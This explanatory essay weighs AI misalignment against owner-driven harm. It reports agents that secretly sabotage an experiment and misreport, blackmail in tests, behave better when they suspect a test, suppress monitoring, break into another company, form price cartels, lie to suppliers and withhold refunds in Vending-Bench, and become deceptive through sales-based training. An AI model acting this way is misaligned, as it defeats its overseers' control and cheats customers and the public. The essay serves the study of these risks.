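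The last result is the most encouraging, because a model trained on advice cannot simply have memorised the right answers to the test. Memorising is a real risk when the training resembles the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar situations, and it blackmailed almost nobody in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Anthropic says its methods still cannot rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

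### A secretly altered experiment

Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, ran a newer set of experiments in 2026. In one, a model works as a research agent at an AI company. The team plans to remove the parts of another model that are linked to introspection, its ability to report on itself. The agent finds messages showing that it has already objected on ethical grounds, that the project leader has overruled it, and that the experiment will run that night.

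In the transcript Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment, the team would just restart it. It secretly swapped a file so that the experiment would run normally but change nothing. It then reported success and admitted the swap only when the project leader asked direct questions.

The researchers tested 12 models 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, secretly made an unauthorised backup in one run. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but most of them often blocked or changed the experiment and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 7. Open interference is much less dangerous than sabotage because people can reverse it, but the agent has still overridden a decision that was not its to make.

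Twenty runs are too few to show that a model won't sabotage an experiment. A model that does so one time in ten would have about a 12% chance of not doing it in any of the 20 runs. The comparison may also be unfair to Gemini, since the researchers refined the scenario mainly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A slightly different story might have led another model to behave just as badly.

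### What if a model suspects a test?

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. It committed secret sabotage at a similar rate in those runs (7 of 12) and in the others (4 of 8). There were too few runs to tell whether suspicion made a difference, and a model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a bigger problem when the test results are good. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the runs it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in nine runs out of ten, researchers will measure a misbehavior rate of 2%. Customers will see a rate closer to 20%, because the model is less likely to mistake their real work for a test.

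For this reason METR found the crudeness of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring. A model that cheats so openly would probably also reveal more serious problems. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% may therefore mean that OpenAI has largely trained the habit out, or that the model recognises Gray Swan's scenarios. Test scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, but records from real use could, if companies monitor that use and publish what they find.

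In early 2026 a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. Those systems would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, as they can cover a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. By October, OpenAI had discovered that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the lawsuit described in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*.

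### Contrived stories and human words

One objection is that the experiments are contrived. Few companies would let an assistant read about both its own replacement and an executive's affair at around the same time. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may also continue a familiar plot. Lynch and colleagues admit that they deliberately searched for failures and that simulations never perfectly copy real use.

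That objection is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast. It has little force against the cases in METR's catalogue, which leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it does not apply to the break-in, which nobody staged. The break-in did happen under unusual conditions, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, asked agents to attack software and given many of them impossible tasks. But customers often give agents impossible tasks without knowing it. In one of the UK institute's tests, a setup mistake had again made a task impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's own systems.

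In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also objected that much of the research on "scheming" AI had the same faults as attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. They argued that the ape researchers had read human traits into the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

The July transcripts make this mistake easy because they are full of excited exclamations and talk of sacrifice. The agents learned to write from people, so their emotional language is weak evidence of what goes on inside them. The investigators' AI assistant also tended to take the agents' side, so it may have picked more dramatic anecdotes.

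Researchers can avoid most of the problem by defining misbehaviour by what a system does. The same institute's 2026 study counts as cheating any shortcut to a goal that falls outside the task or breaks its rules, according to National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”*. The institute adds that the label need not imply intent to deceive. Under such a definition, hundreds of agents misbehaved when they broke into another company's computers against their instructions. The dispute over human words affects only the explanation of why they did it. That explanation still matters for predicting what they might do next, so the critics are right to ask for better evidence about motives.

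### Was it negligence?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses stories of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a company culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The suit puts into legal form the first view of AI risk, that the owners are the danger and talk of disobedient machines distracts from them.

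Much of the record supports him. Agents had gained full control of the shared software system by 26 June and were already using it to leave messages. On 4 July they overloaded it and caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI then replaced the system, which erased the messages, and allowed the experiments to restart on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again a day later. OpenAI's technical report shows that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The complaint adds that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

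Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

OpenAI describes the same events differently. It called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI company has identified. Saying that no human directed the attack makes OpenAI sound less guilty, and perhaps its product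 more impressive. Bonta also has an interest in how the attack is described, because he is trying to win the lawsuit.

The two accounts are compatible. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and the risk here was that agents would do harmful things nobody had asked them to do. If the agents had kept to their instructions, OpenAI's weak isolation would have done no damage. Bonta's case therefore depends on behaviour that he associates with science fiction. He states in the complaint that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably and often take deceptive and destructive actions to complete their tasks, and he quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

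Misalignment doesn't excuse OpenAI either. Someone who knows that their dog bites is more to blame for leaving the gate open, even though they never told it to bite anyone. Likewise, the more OpenAI knew about its agents' tendency to break rules, the more care it should have taken.

The July attack needed both problems, but either can occur without the other. In Anthropic's tests, people made a mistake and the models may have done little more than follow instructions. In the UK institute's test, a model tried to break in, but the security measures stopped it and raised an alert.

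A court can order a company to isolate and monitor its agents better, but that does not change the agents' goals. An agent that books travel or manages a company's accounts cannot work in isolation, because it needs the internet and its user's passwords. The safety of those agents depends much more on their training.

Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from unlawful conduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The penalties could be small. If the court counted each of the 80 reported cases as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total. An order to change how the company tests its models would matter far more than a penalty of that size.

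OpenAI is the obvious defendant in the suit because it trained the agents and set up and ran the test. Responsibility is harder to assign for the agent whose article attacked the matplotlib maintainer. One company trained the underlying model, other developers wrote the software that turned it into an agent with broad permissions, and somebody else set it to work. Perhaps none of them wanted the article, but each could have made it less likely.

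## Can AI cheat the public for profit without being told to?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face earned OpenAI nothing, but an agent that sets prices or runs a shop could make money for its owner by breaking rules, even if the owner asked only for profit. Researchers have produced this behavior many times in simulations. There is much less evidence from real markets, and most of it concerns prices.

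### How rivals keep prices high without talking

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each makes $10,000 a week if both charge a high price, and $6,000 if both charge the competitive price. If one undercuts while the other keeps its price high, the cheaper station takes most of the customers and makes $14,000.

Suppose each station keeps its price high as long as the other does, and switches to the competitive price for good once the other undercuts it. A station that undercuts the other gains $4,000 in the first week and loses $4,000 in every later week. Whether undercutting is worth it depends on the station's patience, meaning the value it puts today on a dollar it will earn next week. With a patience of 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar earned the week after is worth 81 cents.

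If we call patience *d*, the later losses are worth 4(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), in thousands of dollars, which adds up to 4*d*/(1 – *d*). Cheating does not pay if that is at least as large as the gain of 4. The same reasoning works for any set of profits and gives this condition:

patience ≥ (cheating profit – collusive profit) / (cheating profit – competitive profit)

Here that is (14 – 10) / (14 – 6) = 0.5. If both stations value next week's dollar at 50 cents or more, they can keep charging the high price without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion. Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Drivers may therefore pay a cartel's price even though nobody has broken the law.

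Software makes the condition easier to meet because it can watch a rival's prices all day. If a station responds to a price cut within minutes, the cheater earns extra profit only for those minutes, and almost any business values a dollar in ten minutes as much as a dollar now.

The stations also have to see each other's prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the condition to sellers who sometimes miss a price cut. In this example, the patience a station needs rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if its rival notices only half of its price cuts, and to 0.8 if its rival notices only a quarter.

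### Pricing programs that learn

The condition determines when high prices can last, but not whether pricing software would find them. Calvano and three other economists tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each price in each situation and updates it after every round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they still ended up charging more than the competitive price. According to Lee, they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. The two petrol stations would have to do the same to keep collusion going after a lapse.

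Some researchers doubt that all such results are collusion. Lee cites work showing that programs of this kind can get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting too early. The programs also learn slowly. When Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learning programs, they waited until the programs' choices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need more than 11 years for that many rounds, unless it trained the program in a simulation first.

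The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In a 2024 study, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had only predicted demand better, a single station should have gained from it too. This suggests that the two programs competed less aggressively with each other, but we can't tell from this whether they learned to do so themselves or someone had set them to follow the rival's price.

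### Language models as price setters

Language models can set prices without special training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing sellers in runs of 300 rounds. As Garra recounts in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets told the agent to maximise long-run profit, but one added that it should not do anything that undermines profitability, while the other added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

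Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets of instructions, and much higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. Neither set mentioned collusion or retaliation.

The agents kept written notes from round to round, and many of the notes mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. To test whether the notes mattered, the researchers rewound finished runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with worries about a price war and restarted the runs. Prices rose significantly, which is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the price.

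Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper Chinese model. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs under the first instructions, compared with 29% under the second. The wording still affected prices, but the collusion was weaker than in the main experiment, and prices rarely reached the monopoly level.

A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competitors. But a manager who had read this research could choose the more profitable sentence on purpose, and an investigator would have great trouble proving intent. The high price would then be a deliberate way to extract money from customers, as in the first view, though the software would behave the same way in both cases.

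### Does collusion survive in messier markets?

Keppo and colleagues tested how much differences between competitors matter, since real competitors are not identical. In their simulated market, each unit costs $1 to supply. Two competing sellers should charge about $1.47, while a monopolist who owned both would charge $1.92. The agents used a DeepSeek model with instructions stating how much to value future profit. A "patient" agent had a patience of 0.95, and an impatient one had 0. They ran each combination ten times.

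| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price for two sellers | Above the competitive price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| Two patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
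| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. However, they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers join. Their demand formula puts it at about $1.31 for five sellers. The last column corrects for this, which makes the five-seller result less reassuring. The five sellers' prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, so this was hardly a stable cartel, but customers still paid well over the competitive price.

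The result for three sellers is the most striking, because $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist who owned all three would charge. But an agent might also pick $2.00 just because it is a round number.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Two patient agents charged 57% more than the competitive price. That is well above the monopoly price, so it costs the sellers money as well as the customers. Differences between the agents did much less to lower prices here. Prices were still 36% above the competitive price when one agent was impatient and 42% above it when one could not see its rival's history. If newer models behave like this one, ordinary differences between companies won't protect customers much.

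Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competitors to use different kinds of software, because they found that a language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a high price together. Given Lee's study, this approach seems less promising when all the competitors use language models. He built a market with four sellers and ran each combination of cheap models from four companies in it 20 times. Each unit costs 1.00, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. A seller's profit is 0.20 under collusion, 0.34 if it undercuts the others and 0.08 under competition, so the condition for collusion is a patience of at least about 0.54.

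| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion that sellers captured |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | None |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Mixing Gemini and Claude made collusion worse, while a market with one of each model was close to competitive. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the others. The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, so the sellers gained nothing from them. Those customers were worse off than they would have been under a well-run cartel. High prices can therefore come from software that is bad at pricing, and a regulator who measures only the sellers' profits would miss them.

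In the mixed markets, the model that held the price up usually didn't profit most. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and settled at a higher price than Claude or DeepSeek, which both earned more by charging a few cents less. A court that looked for the company with the biggest gains could easily miss the one whose model kept prices high.

One remedy is to tell the agent not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini, two patient agents cut their prices to about $1.04, which leaves so little profit that few owners would keep the instruction. But in *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that a written ban brought no reliable improvement in a market where companies choose how much of each product to make and can collude by dividing the products between them. Severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without any rules, and in 5.6% when a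 separate system watched the market and penalised offenders. Both studies included GPT-5 mini, so the effect of a ban seems to depend on the market or the wording as well as on the model.

These results give each view some support. People choose the goal, write the instructions and keep the money. But the same instructions produce a near-monopoly with one model and something close to competition with another, and an owner who buys the software could not easily know which to expect.

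### RealPage and the sharing of data

People left much less to the software in the case of RealPage, whose programs recommend rents to American landlords. The US Justice Department objected to RealPage's use of competitors' private information. According to Keppo and colleagues, the government's theory was that sharing such data helps competitors coordinate. The case ended in a settlement that targets this use of private information.

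This is plausible because collusion is easier to sustain when sellers can detect a rival's price cuts. A landlord who cuts the rent in a private lease might take tenants from a rival without the rival noticing, so cheating is tempting. A program that draws on everyone's leases removes much of that temptation. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, hiding one seller's past prices from the other reduced the overcharge from 22% to 7%.

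The people who designed RealPage's service decided to collect the landlords' data, and other people chose to buy the service, so RealPage is an example of AI as a tool. A regulator can deal with it by restricting what data the program may use. That remedy would do little about petrol stations, which display their prices publicly.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

An agent that runs a whole business has many more ways to cheat than one that only sets prices. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, built a simulation called Vending-Bench to measure how well models run a business. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers. It has instructions to do whatever it takes to end up with as much money as possible, but they don't suggest any particular trick. In the solo version,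 Vending-Bench 2, some suppliers try to exploit the agent, and the score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

Inc. reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished its solo year with about $8,017, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made about $5,478. Claude made some of its money dishonestly. It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", though it was also buying elsewhere, and got a 40% discount. It also invented quotes from other suppliers. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then chose not to pay it. Its own review of the year, quoted by Claude World, lists "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies.

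Andon Labs then found similar behaviour in two more Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. But its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lies or attempts to gain power over competitors by the next model, although it still fixed prices when it had rivals. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than recent predecessors.

It is tempting to conclude that honesty is expensive, but the list of what went wrong suggests otherwise:

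- Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership".
- It often left its machine mostly empty.
- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.
- It accepted roughly twice the price that Opus 4.7 got from suppliers.

Only the last of these could plausibly result from honesty, since Opus 4.7 sometimes bargained with invented quotes. The others are plain mistakes. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it filled its working memory and had to keep shortening its records. With less reasoning it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat easier to fool than Opus 4.7 in several tests of agents, including with instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

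In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a new solo record in Andon Labs' vending tests, with an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed. Anthropic had just described it as the least deceptive of its recent models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in Andon Labs' tests it made up bids from suppliers, broke truces with competitors and ignored requests for refunds. A model that is more honest than its predecessors in most tests can still cheat when cheating is profitable.

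### Competing with other machines

In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can send one another emails, goods and money. Arena results aren't comparable with solo results, because each model's income depends on which other models take part.

Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there and recruited all three competitors. Opus 4.8 did this less often, but in one run it identified the risk that someone might report it for collusion and still raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against competitors that charged less than the agreed price. This was open price-fixing by email, which would be illegal for real companies. The agents in the pricing experiments could not message each other.

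In the five Arena runs in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the results suggest but don't establish that Fable 5 colludes more readily.

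Fable 5's reasoning also contradicted itself. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In another case, according to NeuronFeed, it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A real company might do this legally, since matching a rival's price requires no agreement.

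Cheating did not reliably increase profits in the Arena. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which received hundreds of refund requests and paid none. GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels in that round, but its results show that a company can have an agent that is both fairly honest and profitable.

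Andon Labs told every model to do "whatever it takes", but they behaved very differently, so the differences must come mostly from training, as the second view would predict. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, and its reasoning shows that it recognised price-fixing as wrong. A defender of the models could still say that they did what Andon Labs asked, and a person who gave an employee such a reckless instruction in a real shop would deserve much of the blame.

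The models often noticed that they were in a simulation. This may have made them behave worse, whereas the earlier worry in this debate was that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, so it might treat real customers more fairly. When Opus 4.8 declined to cheat, it seemed to fear punishment, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics. Fear of punishment is a less reassuring reason, because an agent that is honest only because it expects to be caught may start cheating once it learns that nobody is checking.

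### Training a model to win customers

The vending machine agents' behavior came from earlier training. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied what happens when the business itself trains the model to win customers. The title refers to an essay about competition that pushes everyone to act in ways that leave them all worse off.

The researchers used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling products, writing campaign statements for election candidates and posting about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches. An audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each pitch.

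After training, the models won more often, and another AI system, GPT-4o, found more problems in what they wrote. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. The trained model described the case as soft silicone, which appeared nowhere in the product description. In another, a post about a bombing raised the number of deaths from 78 to 80.

El and Zou summarise their results in pairs, such as a 6.3% gain in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The gain comes from head-to-head comparisons, in which the audience preferred the trained model's pitch about 56.3% of the time. It does not measure an increase in the number of products sold.

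The gain and the harm in each pair also do not always come from the same training run. The sales gain comes from Llama trained only on winning pitches, while the rise in deception comes from Llama trained on the audience's thoughts as well. In the election pair, the gain comes from Llama and the harm from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single run. The following table shows how the harms changed in the runs that produced the headline gains.

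| Run with the headline gain | Harm | Before training | After training | Relative rise | Rise in the headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama (gain of 6.3 points) | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% | 14.0% |
| Elections, Llama (gain of 4.9 points) | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | 26.2% | 22.3% |
| Elections, Llama (same run) | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
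| Social media, Qwen (gain of 7.5 points) | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% | 188.6% |
| Social media, Qwen (same run) | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

The researchers tested each model on 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, so the rise from 2.28% to 2.41% in the sales run means one or two extra misleading pitches. The social media increase is much larger, from 17 false posts to about 49.

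Competition for an audience does not always make a model less truthful. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with one kind of training and to 5.53% with the other, even though the audience liked its posts more. Lying does not always win customers, either. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in a run that made its pitches hardly any more popular. Still, harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, which is too consistent to dismiss.

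El and Zou also tested the trained Llama's product descriptions on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same advantage as with simulated buyers. The participants only said which description made them more likely to buy, and had no money at stake, but the result suggests that the training's effect isn't limited to simulated buyers.

Nobody in this experiment wanted the models to lie. They were trained on sales because sales are easy to count, and a sale made with a false claim about silicone counts as much as one made with a true claim. This is reward hacking with a commercial score, so it supports the second view's account of how things go wrong. The first view explains why a company would choose that score and might not look closely at a model that sells well.

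### Training a model to please its users

A company could avoid sales targets and instead train its model on whether users like the answers, but approval is also an imperfect measure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong or misleading answers more persuasive.

Suppose, for example, that users approve of 90% of correct answers, 60% of wrong answers that sound confident and 20% of wrong answers that sound unsure. If the model can find the correct answer, training rewards it for giving that answer. If it can't, sounding confident earns it three times as much approval as sounding unsure. Training could encourage flattery in the same way, because many people like to hear that they are right.

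The users in this example approve wrong answers because they cannot check everything, not because they are careless. The model gets its reward when they approve, perhaps weeks before they discover the mistake. A company that uses such ratings may sincerely want to please its customers, and it also earns more when they come back. Unlike a false sales pitch, a pleasing answer gives neither the company nor its customers an immediate reason to complain.

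### From simulations to real shops

Companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices, so Keppo and colleagues could not yet study the effects in real markets. A simulation can show that a kind of cheating is possible and what makes it more likely, but not how much customers are losing to it. Simulated markets also tend to leave out things that restrain real businesses. A real shop that never paid refunds would soon get bad reviews, and its customers could ask their banks to reverse the payments.

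There have been small trials with real customers. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to generate profits, with no mention of doing whatever it takes, and Anthropic considered it close to success. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had seven real vending machines by that month, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. The company monitors them for deception, scams and attempts to gain power. These machines serve few people and have attentive owners, so they are a much easier test than a large retailer with millions of customers.

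The owner's attention matters because this kind of misbehaviour can be profitable. OpenAI had a strong reason to stop its agents from attacking another company, since the attack brought it bad publicity and a lawsuit. But a shop owner whose agent gets 40% off by lying to a supplier sees only a better margin. El and Zou make a similar point about deceptive sales pitches and disinformation, which hurt mostly the public unless a court holds the company liable.

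If an owner discovers the lie and chooses to keep the agent running, the case belongs to the first view, AI as a tool. But many owners may never discover it. The agent's messages would usually contain the evidence, as they did at Andon Labs, but one simulated year in Vending-Bench produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and somebody would have to read them or pay for a system that does.

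## How different is a misaligned AI from a profit-driven corporation?

An AI agent that lies to suppliers to raise a shop's profit is doing what dishonest companies did long before computers existed. In 2017 two science-fiction writers went much further, arguing that companies already are the kind of machine that people fear, one that pursues a single goal no matter how much it harms everyone else.

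### One comparison, two conclusions

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang begins with an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI built to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. To Chiang this sounds like a technology startup, which also tries to grow exponentially and crush its competitors. He says the strawberry picker lacks "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thinks companies lack it too, and that although the people who run them can reflect, the market doesn't reward them for it.

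Chiang concludes that the fear of superintelligence is a projection. Technology billionaires imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because they run their own businesses that way. He thinks the fear is probably sincere but doubts that it reflects a real threat, and he worries more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

In a speech to a computer congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross (2017) called companies "very old, very slow AIs". One company makes cars and another sells insurance, but both need revenue to survive, much as a mammal needs to breathe. This shared need despite different goals is an institutional form of instrumental convergence. People have long practised restraining companies' pursuit of revenue, with some success. For example, seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and regulation has since made cars much safer.

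Stross also described how regulation fails. Agencies hire their experts from the industries they oversee, and the law is slow. Uber had existed for eight years and spread around the world before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. He expected the law to do even worse against true AIs, because they would change faster than courts and parliaments can. In 2017 he saw little sign that self-directed AI was coming, but his prediction about true AIs matters more now that companies run agents that pursue a goal for days.

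The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He wrote that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, but that this does not prove nobody will ever build one. He also pointed out that the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later. These are good objections to Chiang's claim about projection, but they do not address his complaint about the power of large technology companies, which could be true whatever happens with superintelligence.

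Chiang writes that he used to find it odd that the AI in these stories could solve problems no human can, yet never asked whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that companies behave the same way. This similarity makes such an AI more believable. People inside a company may see the harm it does, but the company carries on because it earns money for doing something else. The Slate Star Codex post gives the example of Facebook, where staff know that people enjoy offline friendships but have no business reason to act on it. An AI could also understand the harm it does and carry on, if its training rewarded something else.

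### What holds companies back

Other people find the comparison reassuring. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* describes Katja Grace's argument that the record of corporations is a reason to doubt the basic case for AI risk. It replies that the governments of the United States and China are a better guide to what a very powerful AI might do, because they are far more powerful than any company, and the history of governments is much less comforting.

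How much we can learn about AI from the record of companies depends on why companies have not done worse. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives several reasons. A tobacco company can sell a deadly product for decades, but its staff would balk at a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. An executive who had a rival's boss murdered would risk prison, while other people would get much of the gain. Every company also has to deal with competitors, governments and trading partners that are at least as clever as it is.

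Companies are not much cleverer than their employees, except at work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it would have played about as well as the best Go player on its staff. A company also cannot think faster than the people in it.

Several of these brakes depend on people doing the work:

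| What restrains a company | What happens when AI does the work |
|---|---|
| Staff can refuse an order or report it | It depends on training. In the attack on Hugging Face, few agents refused and none alerted a person. |
| It needs workers | This brake weakens with each job that AI takes over. |
| It needs customers | This remains as long as people have money to spend. |
| It acts at human speed | This disappears wherever people stop approving each step. |
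| Courts can fine it and jail its managers | This still deters the people in charge, but prison does not deter software. |
| A court can dissolve it | This works if people know where the software is running and can switch it off. |
| Its rivals are about as strong | This remains if other companies and governments have AI that is about as good. |

The checks that AI weakens protect the public from bad owners as well as from misaligned AI. Today, a debt collector who wants to send out thousands of forged court orders needs staff willing to forge them, but with an obedient AI he could do it alone. An AI that refused would protect the public from him, but developers have to choose what it should refuse, because a model that refused any order that conflicted with its own preferences would itself be hard to control.

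### Losing control without a rebellion

A position between the two views holds that as these brakes weaken, ordinary profit-seeking ends in a loss of control, even if no machine ever rebels. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest account of it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and so cannot neglect people completely. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

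A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because she earns money by doing something useful herself. If AI did all this work, including hers, the coffee might become cheaper, but she would need another source of money.

Competition could push companies to hand decisions as well as jobs to AI. Suppose two supermarket chains use equally good AI to choose suppliers, set prices and order stock. Managers at one chain review every decision and overrule a tenth of them, while the other chain lets the software run. If the AI is usually right, the first chain has higher costs and reacts more slowly, so its directors have to end the reviews or lose business. The owners may be richer as a result, but they no longer make many of the decisions, even though the software has always followed its instructions.

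Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a worse outcome for the economy. In the milder one, people live well on shares or state payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy looks rich.

An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, which has been a natural safeguard for culture. AI systems could write and spread such ideas without needing a healthy human community. A small early example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about it online, and their articles became training material for later models. A few lines of instructions can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.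 Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because machines reproduce it easily.

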